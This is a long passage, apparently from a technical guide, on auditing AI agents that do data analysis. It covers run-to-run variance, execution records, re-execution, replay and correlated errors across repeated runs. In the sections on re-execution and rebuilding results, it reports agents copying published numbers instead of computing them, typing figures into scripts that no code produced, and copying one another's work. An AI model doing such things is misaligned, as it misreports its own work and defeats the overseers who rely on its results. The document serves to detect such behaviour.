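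SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, soon added a mode based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Users can also give each request a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. An auditor could therefore run an analysis at a normal temperature with twenty different seeds and later reproduce any run exactly, as long as the tools also returned the same output.

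Two later systems try to reduce the slowdown. LLM-42 generates text in the usual fast way, then checks it in blocks with a fixed-order calculation. If a token fails the check, the system discards the rest of the block and continues from the corrected token. Only requests that need repeatable output go through the check. Gond and colleagues tested a server handling eleven requests, one of which needed repeatable output. SGLang's mode for repeatable output slowed all eleven, and the server's total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415, compared with 911 under LLM-42.

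CoRun instead keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy requests, and it processes each prompt separately before the model starts to answer. Zhao and colleagues report that CoRun produced 15% to 324% more output per second than batch-invariant software. They tested repeatability directly on at most eight tokens per answer, which is short given that the Feynman answers matched for 102 tokens. However, their test was stricter than a comparison of text because it also required the tokens' probabilities to match exactly. They also prove that the output repeats, provided that certain assumptions about the underlying routines hold.

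When every request needs repeatable output, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's mode on all but one workload, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than their batch-invariant baseline. The results may differ partly because the amount of discarded work depends on the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens from one small model and 45% of those from a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. A rounding difference can change which parts that model uses.

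Anyone who runs an open model locally can turn on batch invariance in SGLang or the similar program vLLM. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek uses repeatable execution for its V4 model to help with debugging and training. In January 2026, however, Gond and colleagues described the technique as largely confined to debugging and verification. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a model they accessed through Mistral's own commercial service still gave varying output at temperature zero. Customers should therefore assume that a hosted agent's output will vary unless the provider explicitly guarantees otherwise.

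Even if CoRun's guarantee held perfectly, it would not cover changes in hardware, software version or number format, and a small change to the prompt can also lead the agent to a different analysis. More importantly, the analysis the agent repeats is arbitrary. A perfectly repeatable agent at temperature zero would drop the blanks every time, and an overseer would never see the other way of handling them, which had a 40% chance in the original probabilities. Repeatable output helps an auditor trace how an agent reached a result, but it is not evidence that the result is right.

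### Counting successes over several attempts

Coding benchmarks show how often these differences change an outcome, because each task comes with a test that an attempt either passes or fails. Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

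pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how dependable they are:

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 70% of the time on every task | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest | 70% | 96% | 51% |

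With a single run of each task, both agents would score around 70%. Only repeated runs show that the second agent succeeds every time on some tasks.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate the two measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c out of m runs of a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

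### How much the outcomes vary

Bjarnason and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in February 2026. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests, to test every combination of three open models, two *scaffolds* (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Each of the twelve combinations attempted every problem ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

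For each combination of model and scaffold, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the problems across runs with the same scaffold and settings. A developer who ran an old and a new agent once each could easily mistake such a gap for progress. Detecting a real improvement of two points takes an estimated nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

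Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more consistent. Their standard deviation stayed the same for two of the six model-scaffold pairs and rose for the other four, though with ten runs each the rises could be due to chance. This fits what Cui and Alexander saw in the New Brunswick data. Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold.

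Results on individual problems were far less stable than the overall scores. With the other scaffold and its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference between the last two figures means that on about 37% of the problems, five attempts would include both a success and a failure. For the strongest agent, which averaged 63.5%, the share was 27%. Over 500 problems, lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancel out, so the overall score varies by only a few points, but an overseer who asks an agent one question gets no such averaging.

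The agents still solved some problems reliably. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%, not 15.5%.

How much a score varies between runs also depends on how the benchmark calculates it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, entered five models in the same eight programming contests three times. They rated the models with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in the first run, then 1,503 and 1,483, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1,919 and 1,948. A rating based on eight contests can depend on very few problems. In one contest, DeepSeek v3.1's rating differed by 1,348 points between two runs because it solved one problem in one run and none in the other.

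### Benchmarks with steadier results

Some experiments found much less variation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, gave agents 50 tasks in analysing biological data from individual cells, and ran four models three times each. The main scores, including the success rate, were largely stable. For the two models they checked task by task, most results did not change, and the rest stayed within 10%.

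This is closer to data analysis than fixing software is, so it is evidence that an agent's results don't always change from run to run. However, Liu and colleagues built each task around a particular analytical tool and compared the results with those of a reference script, so the agents probably had fewer choices to make than in an open question. Agents can also be consistent by failing the same way each time. Even the best combination of model and scaffold scored only about 0.4 for agreement with the reference results, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that most tasks failed or matched only in part.

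In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. A hidden program checks whether the agent's plan obeys the rules and is good enough to pass. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times with the same set-up, and on average it passed 39.6% of easy tasks, 28.5% of medium tasks and 13.7% of hard tasks. They describe the variation between runs as modest, and it did not change this pattern of difficulty.

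Their counts for individual tasks look less steady:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed in all three runs | Passed in one or two | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Medium | 41 | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| Hard | 34 | 1 | 10 | 23 |

The agent passed 47 tasks at least once, but only 14 of them every time. The outcome of the other 33, almost a third of the benchmark, depended on the run. A stable average is therefore good evidence of how an agent performs over many tasks, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether any one answer is right.

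### Open questions have no test

When a coding task has a reliable test, variation can be useful, because a developer can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes. A high pass@5 therefore has practical value. The agency in the complaints example can't do this, because it has no test that shows which treatment of the blanks is correct.

Pass^5 has no direct equivalent either. An overseer can count how many of five runs agree, but runs can agree without succeeding. Because the benchmarks measure success, their percentages don't predict how often two analyses of an open question will disagree.

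Benchmark designers tend to leave out such questions. Li and colleagues excluded tasks that were mainly open-ended analysis or hard to score automatically. Zheng and colleagues dropped 111 contest problems because they could not verify the answers.

As a more general safeguard, Mandl and colleagues suggest accepting a model's output only if it meets conditions set in advance. They point out that several different results may meet the same conditions. This is often harmless in software, where two different patches can both fix a bug. But in the complaints example, if the conditions don't cover blank closing dates, a report that the rate rose and a report that it fell will both pass.

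## Re-executing the saved code

The quickest way to check an agent's conclusion is to re-execute its saved code and see whether it reproduces the reported numbers, which often takes only minutes. An auditor should do this first, because there is little point in asking whether other runs agree with a rate of 26.9% if the script behind it returns a different number or doesn't run at all.

Re-running a saved script can produce different output even though no model is involved, because the output depends on the data files, the installed software, any random numbers the script draws, and sometimes the date. An auditor can restore these conditions only if the execution record includes them.

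### What the execution record has to hold

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and other instructions | The auditor doesn't know exactly what question the agent was answering |
| Model version and settings | Later fresh runs may use a different model, and the auditor can't separate that change from ordinary variation |
| All code, including commands outside the final script | The final script may need a file that an unsaved command created |
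| Data files and their hashes | Somebody may have corrected or replaced the data since the run |
| Version of every installed package | A newer version may have different defaults or may break the code |
| Random seeds | Any result that uses random numbers changes each time |
| Date and system settings | A script that uses the current date may return a different number next month |
| Logs, including errors and retries | The auditor can't see warnings, failed steps or earlier attempts |
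| Every output | The auditor has nothing to compare with the new results |

An auditor can re-execute the saved code without the prompt or the model version, but will need both for fresh runs. These details are hard to reconstruct months later.

A *hash* is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so an auditor can quickly confirm that the data are the same by comparing hashes. But a hash doesn't show what changed, as Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*. To find that out, the auditor needs the original file.

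Khatchadourian's own logs were incomplete and partly wrong. They covered 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate a transaction alert. When an agent's decisions on a case changed between runs, the logging program rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool outputs empty, so nobody could use them to check whether the agent's statements matched the evidence it had received. The logs also gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had not set one. A record is safer if the logging program only adds to it and saves each request exactly as it went to the provider.

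*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a suitable log format, with one line for every model call and every tool call. A line for a model call records the messages, settings, tool descriptions and response. A line for a tool call records the tool's name, inputs, result and any error. Each line also identifies the state of the working folder before and after the call, so the system can restore the files as they were at that point.

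Simpler records of an agent's work often omit how intermediate files were made. Suppose the agent in the complaints example deletes the 800 blank records with a one-line command, saves the rest as a new file, and writes a final script that reads the new file. The script returns 26.9% every time, and nothing in it shows that a fifth of the records are missing. The auditor should therefore start from the files the agency gave the agent and run every step.

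### Running the check

The auditor starts with a new virtual machine or container that has only the operating system and the packages listed in the record. After checking the data against their hashes, the auditor switches off the network, so that a script that downloads something without the auditor knowing will fail, and runs the code without editing it. If the code needs a small repair, such as a corrected file path, the auditor should write it down. If a repair changes the analysis, the auditor is no longer testing the saved code.

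Next, the auditor should list every figure in the report, including those in tables and charts, and find the output each came from. They should set a tolerance for each kind of figure before looking at the results. Counts should match exactly. The agent rounded a rate of 26.875% (860 divided by 3,200) to 26.9%, so a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points allows only for rounding. A confidence interval calculated from random resamples needs a wider tolerance if the record has no seed. In that case, the auditor can run the code several times and check whether the reported interval is typical of the results.

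*reproducible agent trajectory*, a note on the website of Monperrus, one of Bjarnason's co-authors, sets a stricter standard for a coding session. Replaying the agent's file edits from a known starting version must recreate the final files, and rerunning its commands must produce byte-for-byte identical output. This is too strict for deciding whether a conclusion holds up, since a command that prints the time would fail. But a failure is a useful clue that the session depended on something missing from the record, such as a package, a file or a random seed.

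When a figure doesn't match, the auditor can first check for changed data, different package versions and missing seeds, which are the quickest causes to rule out. The date of the run is easier to overlook. Suppose a script fills each blank closing date with the current date and counts the complaints closed within thirty days. An agent that ran it on 10 January 2026 would have counted every blank complaint filed since 11 December as resolved on time. If there were 40 of these, it would have reported 900 out of 4,000, or 22.5%. An auditor who runs the same script in March gets 21.5%, because those 40 complaints have by then been open for more than thirty days.

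If the conditions are all the same, the fault may be in the report. The agent may have changed the code after writing the text or copied a number from an earlier attempt.

### Figures that no code produced

An agent can also report a number that no program calculated. The auditor will notice this when looking for the matching output. It is harder to notice if the agent typed the number into the script, because a script that only prints 26.9 will pass every re-execution.

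*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in agents asked to rebuild the results of published social-science papers. In early trials, agents that could see the published results often copied them. The final system hid the results and the original code, and an audit searched the agents' scripts for statistical results typed in as numbers rather than calculated from the data. A simple additional test is to delete half the rows and run the script again. If an estimate doesn't change at all, it probably didn't come from the data.

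The same problem can arise when the auditor is an agent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers, with the original data and code. Ten of the tasks were impossible because material was missing, and both agents identified all ten. When the agents also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because they tended to take the expected number from the paper. An agent that re-executes code for an audit should therefore not see the report. A separate program can compare the agent's output with the reported figures.

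### How often shared code runs

Code written by human researchers often fails when it is run again. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 9,000 R files that researchers had shared alongside their papers between 2010 and 2020. In a clean environment, 74% of the files stopped with an error. *OpenSAFELY*, a paper about a platform for analysing health records, reports that 56% still failed after automatic repairs to file paths, text encoding and missing libraries. It adds that even code that runs to the end can return different numbers from those in the paper it was shared with.

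A more recent study, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026), tested whether reported numbers could be reproduced. It drew a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Researchers had made their data available for only 24% of the papers. The team rebuilt some other datasets from their original sources and could assess 143 papers in total, rating 53.6% of those precisely reproducible. Rates were higher in economics and political science, in newer papers, and in journals that require data sharing. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a press release about the study, says that most results can be reproduced when both data and code are available.

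Agents don't reliably do better when they write code for somebody else to run. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave the same 100 programming tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Every prompt asked for code that would be "100% reproducible", with a complete list of packages. Of the 300 resulting projects, 68.3% worked on a clean machine without changes. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

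Missing packages caused only about a tenth of the failures. Most came from mistakes in the code, such as bad syntax or wrong file paths. Code that an agent has already run should contain fewer of these mistakes, because they would have stopped the original run too. The figures are for models from 2025, so current failure rates may be lower.

Another of their findings matters more for an execution record. The projects typically listed three packages but used an average of 37 when they ran. Most of the others were packages that the listed ones depend on. An installer fetches these automatically, so the short list often worked at the time. But if the record fixes only the three listed versions, the installer may fetch newer versions of the others next year. The record should therefore list every package and its version from the machine that ran the analysis.

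Agents can now repair many of these problems. In the experiment with 221 tasks, Claude Code returned the right answer on 93.4% and Codex on 62.1%. Apart from the impossible tasks, the benchmark used only code that had given identical results in three manual runs, so faulty original code doesn't explain the failures. Codex often failed on missing R packages and on file paths that existed only on the original author's computer, while Claude Code fixed such problems every time. These repairs save an auditor a lot of work, but an agent could also change the analysis while making them, so the auditor should ask for a list of every edit.

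### Rebuilding a result from its description

If the code is gone, someone can try to recreate it from the report's description of the method. Two experiments tested how well this works.

Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex try to reproduce 72 coefficients from two tables in the published immigration study mentioned earlier. Each agent did ten runs at each of five levels of information. At the lowest level, the agents had only the research question. The next three levels added the methods text, then the published results, then the authors' code. At the highest level, the agents had the full set of materials and web access. An exact match required the same odds ratio, z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) and number of stars for statistical significance.

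Codex matched 1.1% of the coefficients exactly when given the methods text, and Claude Code matched less than 1%. When the agents were also given the published results, Codex's rate rose to 39.4%, though it could then see the numbers it was trying to reach, and Claude Code's stayed below 1%. The agents reproduced everything except a misprint once they had the original code. The published table has two stars beside a coefficient with a z-score of 2.458, but there should be one according to the table's legend.

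The agents recovered the direction of the results far more often. Given only the methods text, Claude Code matched the published sign and significance for 68.6% of the coefficients, and Codex matched them for 77.8%.

Many of the misses that Alizadeh and colleagues inspected came from the four undocumented choices mentioned earlier:

- how to treat the "no answer" code in the income data
- whether to count people outside the labour force as self-employed
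- how to sort the two surveys' education codes into three categories
- which country to use as the baseline when allowing for differences between countries

The authors' archived code settled all four. Each was a silent decision, a choice that appears in the code but not in the written report.

Kohler and colleagues ran a broader test of seven combinations of model and scaffold on 48 papers in economics and political science, all of which human checkers had already reproduced using the original code. The agents received a description of each paper's methods, the data, and the results tables with the numbers removed. Their coefficients had the same sign as the published ones 75% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% for guessing that every coefficient is positive. For the best combination, GPT-5.4 with the OpenCode scaffold, more than 80% of the coefficients were within 1.96 original standard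 errors of the published values. These figures exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce, which were 12% to 33% of the total, depending on the agent.

Kohler and colleagues then had another agent compare the new code with the original and look for the cause of each difference. The agent attributed the largest share of the differences to papers that described their methods incompletely or incorrectly. In one case, the data recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper didn't say which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. The shares are rough, because human checkers confirmed 33 of the 49 causes they reviewed and were unsure about another 10.

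A written description is therefore a weak substitute for the code, even in a peer-reviewed journal article. An agent's summary of its own analysis is usually much shorter than the description in such an article.

### Replaying the agent's session

Re-executing the final script doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. An auditor may also want to review the session that produced the script, including the commands that failed and the versions the agent discarded.

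Sending the same prompt to the model again won't recreate the session. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for agents, treats such a rerun as a new experiment. A replay system instead saves every model response and returns the saved responses when the agent's program repeats its requests. The program then takes the same steps without contacting the model.

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and the network, records every request and response, and later replays them with the network switched off. All 250 test replays, across five kinds of workload, were faithful to the original.

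According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), such a guarantee requires the task, code and settings to stay the same. The model doesn't have to give the same answer twice, but the agent's program must do the same thing whenever it receives the same input. The record must include everything from outside that affected the session, including the order in which parallel steps ran. The system must also check that each new request matches the recorded one before returning the saved response.

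A step that reads the computer's clock can break a replay even if every saved response is correct. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict mode that fails when this happens and reports which step caused it.

An auditor should check what a replay feature does. NovaFabric's "exact" mode only reports whether the session had a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call, without running anything. *NovaFabric* promises a repeatable result only in "mocked" mode, which runs the agent's command again with the saved responses.

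Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose recording which earlier results each step used. Their system gives each step v an identifier,

k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u}),

where h is a hash function, σ_v is the definition of the step, x_v is a hash of its inputs, and {k_u} are the identifiers of the steps immediately before it. Suppose the complaints analysis has one step that cleans the data, one that calculates the rate and one that writes the report. Changing the cleaning rule changes all three identifiers, while changing the instructions for the report changes only the last. An auditor can then see which results are out of date and which are still valid.

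Rosen and Rosen tested their system on a policy memo about remote healthcare. When they added irrelevant material about staff recruitment, their system left the memo unchanged in all three trials. An ordinary agent rewrote the memo every time and included that material twice. When they edited the memo's criteria in another test, both approaches updated the memo correctly, but their system took about twice as long. Three trials are too few to measure how reliable their system is, and the ordinary agent didn't have the map of steps that their system used.

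None of these records has to make a new run produce the same result. Mandl and colleagues argue that traceability requires a documented link from the starting material, through the steps taken and the final check, to the accepted result. The documentation has to include the steps because runs can reach the same result in different ways. In one of Khatchadourian's experiments, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. All three runs decided to quarantine a record with a negative price, but only one also called the tool for alerting a person.

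A successful re-execution proves that the reported number came from this code, but other code might have returned a different number. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex rebuild 20 of the papers three times each and gave every table a letter grade for how close it came to the original. For more than 80% of the tables, the grades from the three runs were at most one letter apart. But when they compared the same coefficient between two runs of the same agent, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Re-executing one of those scripts would not have revealed the difference.

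## Repeating the analysis and measuring the spread

The auditor needs a batch of fresh runs to find out what else the agent might have reported. The auditor should settle the design before launching the batch, because it is easy to adjust the rules in favour of a preferred answer after seeing the results.

### Setting up the runs

The prompt should state the estimand, which for the agency is the change in the share of complaints resolved within thirty days. Without it, one run might compare average resolution times, and the spread would mix answers to different questions. If the original prompt was vague, the auditor can run one batch with the original wording and another with the estimand added. Comparing the two batches suggests how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

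The prompt should also include any facts the overseer knows about the data. In the immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues identified four undocumented choices, and a line of documentation for each would have removed the guesswork. But nobody knows what the blank closing dates mean. Telling the agent to drop them would make every run return 26.9% and hide the problem the auditor is looking for.

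The overseer also has to define a failed run. A run can crash, reach its spending limit, or finish without reporting the estimate. *When AI Analysts Disagree* accounts for all 153 agents launched. Two reached the spending limit and one produced nothing, which left 150. Failures were more common in Cui and Alexander's experiment, where GPT-5-mini attempted the five-script version of the New Brunswick task 40 times and produced a regression in 33. None of the 33 regressions showed a significant relationship, so the finished attempts all agreed, but only 82.5% of the attempts launched reached that answer.

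The other seven might have agreed too, but failures aren't always random. If a slow method tends to run out of time, the finished runs will make faster methods look more popular than they are. The overseer should report how many runs were launched as well as how many finished. A run that finishes with an absurd number still counts as finished and should stay in the batch unless somebody finds an error in its code, because deleting results that look wrong makes the agent seem more consistent than it is.

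The auditor should also leave the run under audit out of the batch and compare it with the fresh runs. Someone may have picked it for an audit because its result was surprising, so including it would give surprising results too much weight.

Each run needs its own container, with a read-only copy of the data and no access to earlier code, reports or memory. Agents that share a file system may copy one another, as some did in the trial runs of *When AI Analysts Disagree*. Web access lets an agent look up what a column means, but the agent may also find a published answer to the question. Putting the documentation and the usual software packages in the container removes most of the need for web access.

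Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers. Using a second provider requires another account, another program to configure, and permission to send the data to another company. The runs can be cheap. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, the first report on the 150-agent experiment, Gao and Xiao (2026) give medians of $3.17 and 53 minutes for one independent analysis of 66 gigabytes of market data. At that price, ten runs cost about $32 and 59 runs about $187. Opus runs cost about 1.6 times as much as Sonnet runs.

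Finally, the overseer should record the dates of the runs, because a provider may change a model between batches. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) used two OpenAI models available only under undated names. To test a new instruction on them, Liu also reran the old one and interleaved the two sets of runs, so that any change in the models would affect both. An auditor comparing two prompts can do the same.

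### How many runs to do

Suppose ten runs finish and seven conclude that a claim is supported. The best estimate of the long-run share is 70%, but ten runs are a small sample of what the agent might do. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a share. If p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

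For seven out of ten, this gives 40% to 89%, so the overseer can't be confident that most runs would return "supported". The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with so few runs. When all ten agree, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent would never reach a different conclusion.

The share of pairs of runs that disagree is also useful. If seven of ten runs support a conclusion and three do not, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 47%.

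Unanimous runs leave more doubt than they seem to. If the agent dissents with probability d, the chance that n runs all agree with the usual verdict is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for d gives the highest rate of dissent that is still plausible:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs, d is about 26%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 unanimous runs.

| Runs | 95% interval if 70% say "supported" | Highest plausible rate of dissent if all agree |
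|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 48% to 85% | 14% |
| 50 | 56% to 81% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 3.0% |

Ten runs are usually enough to reveal a common disagreement. If a quarter of the agent's runs reach a different conclusion from the rest, there is a 6% chance that none of them will appear in a sample of ten. An overseer needs about 50 runs to rule out rarer disagreements, or to show that a 70% majority is not due to chance. These calculations assume that the runs are independent draws from a single set-up, so an overseer using two models should do them separately for each.

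An overseer has to fix the number of runs in advance. If each run is equally likely to produce either verdict, an overseer who checks the count after every run and stops as soon as the preferred verdict is ahead will stop within ten runs about 75% of the time.

### Measuring the spread of the estimates

Verdicts don't show how far apart the underlying numbers are. Suppose the agency's overseer does ten runs with each of two models, A and B, and the results are as follows:

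| | Dropped the blanks (+2.9 points) | Counted the blanks as late (−2.5 points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 runs | 2 runs | +1.8 |
| Model B | 3 runs | 7 runs | −0.9 |
| Both | 11 runs | 9 runs | +0.5 |

The middle half of the estimates runs from −2.5 to +2.9, an interquartile range of 5.4 points. Each run reports a standard error of about one point, so the ratio of the interquartile range to the standard error is about 5.4. Sampling error alone would give a ratio of about 1.35, so the agents' choices affect the estimates far more than sampling error does. If the ratio were well below 1.35, the ordinary confidence interval would already cover most of the uncertainty.

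The overseer can also divide the variance of the estimates into two parts. With the same number of runs from each model,

total variance = average variance within a model + variance of the models' averages.

In the example, the total variance of 7.2 is the sum of 5.4 within models and 1.8 between them, so about three quarters of it is within models. An overseer with only one model can therefore find most of the disagreement by repeating the analysis, but would miss most of it if the variance were mainly between models.

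Small batches make the split unreliable. Even if models A and B had the same habits, chance would produce a difference as large as 8 to 2 for one model and 3 to 7 for the other about 7% of the time. A single extreme estimate, such as the 981% growth that one run reported in the European market data, can also dominate the variance. In that case, the overseer can rank the estimates and split the variance of the ranks instead.

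Gao and Xiao report that in the 150-agent experiment, the choice between Sonnet and Opus explained 45% of the variance in the estimated trend in the quoted spread, 13% for market efficiency, 9% for volume, 7% for price impact and 2% for the realized spread. The Sonnet agents split evenly between measuring volume in dollars and in shares, and 80% of the Opus agents chose dollars, so repeated runs of either model would probably have revealed the disagreement. These figures are hard to reconcile with the later statement in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that much of the dispersion comes from differences between models. The two models had different habits, but for most of these properties the larger part of the variance was within each model.

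### Errors that more runs don't remove

The estimate from run i can be written as

yᵢ = θ + s + b + dᵢ,

where θ is the true value, s is the sampling error in the dataset, b is any bias that all the runs share, and dᵢ is the run's own deviation. Averaging many runs shrinks only the last term. Every run analyses the same 8,000 complaints, so if the agency's sample happens to contain too many easy cases from 2025, all the runs will overstate the improvement. The same is true of a bias in the data. If staff began backdating closures in 2025 to meet the thirty-day target, a thousand runs would repeat the error.

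An overseer can't treat 100 runs on the same data as 100 independent studies. If each run has a standard error of one point, the average of all 100 still has a standard error of about one point. Dividing by √100 to get 0.1 would be correct only if each run had analysed a new sample.

Liu measured how much repetition can help. Agents searched simulated stock returns for a variable that predicts them, and each agent analysed 40 samples three times. Variation between runs on the same sample accounted for 26% of the variance in verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5, 41% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 46% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The rest came from differences between samples with equally strong signals. By these figures, averaging ten runs on one sample would remove only 23% of the variance for Opus and 41% for Terra.

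Some of the samples were misleading. Liu examined 80 samples that contained no real predictor. In 41 of them, the best-looking of the eight candidate variables was statistically significant by chance, before correction for testing eight variables. Every new run on such a sample analyzes data with the same false pattern.

### Mistakes that separate programs share

Runs can also share a bias because the agents writing the code tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers have studied this problem in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method was attractive for aircraft and nuclear reactors because, if the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two versions will rarely fail on the same input.

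Knight and Leveson published the classic test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

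Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 such inputs if the failures were unrelated. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared mistakes. Programs from different universities had mistakes in common, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared mistakes with others.

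In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They combined five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Changing the language often made no difference to which inputs failed. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

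The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in a line. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and some conditions were ambiguous. But the circle mistake looks more like an error in geometry, so a clearer prompt might not have prevented it.

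Language models make similar mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to share more errors, even across companies. If that pattern still holds, replacing an old pair of models with a better pair could make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

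In these experiments, shared mistakes can be found by checking against a reference program or an answer key, but an open data analysis has neither. Repeating the analysis would still expose most of the errors in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, because they varied from run to run. The few consistent errors are more dangerous because repetition makes them look like reliable results.

Agreement between runs can also hide an alternative that isn't an error. In the European study, 58% of the human teams averaged relative changes, but none of the 150 Claude agents tried this, and a thousand more runs might never have revealed the choice. Averaging relative changes wasn't necessarily better, though. Menkveld (2026) points out that some of the human estimates were below −100,000% a year, a tail that the AI estimates lacked. To find what every run left out, an overseer has to ask a specialist or look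 at how people have analysed similar data.

### Combining the runs

If the overseer needs a single answer, a *majority vote* is the simplest way to get one. If each run is right 70% of the time and the runs' mistakes are unrelated, the majority of five runs will be right 84% of the time. But if each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Voting favors the answer that the runs give most often, whether or not it is right, and if the runs always make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single run.

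Combining several programs by vote modestly improves the reliability of code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style, so an overseer with a limited budget should add a second model before rewording the prompt.

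Ron and colleagues report a larger benefit. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by vote, failed on 131. However, one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because their members shared a mistake, which voting does little to correct.

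A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But an overseer may not know in advance which model is best, and for an open question there may be no way to find out.

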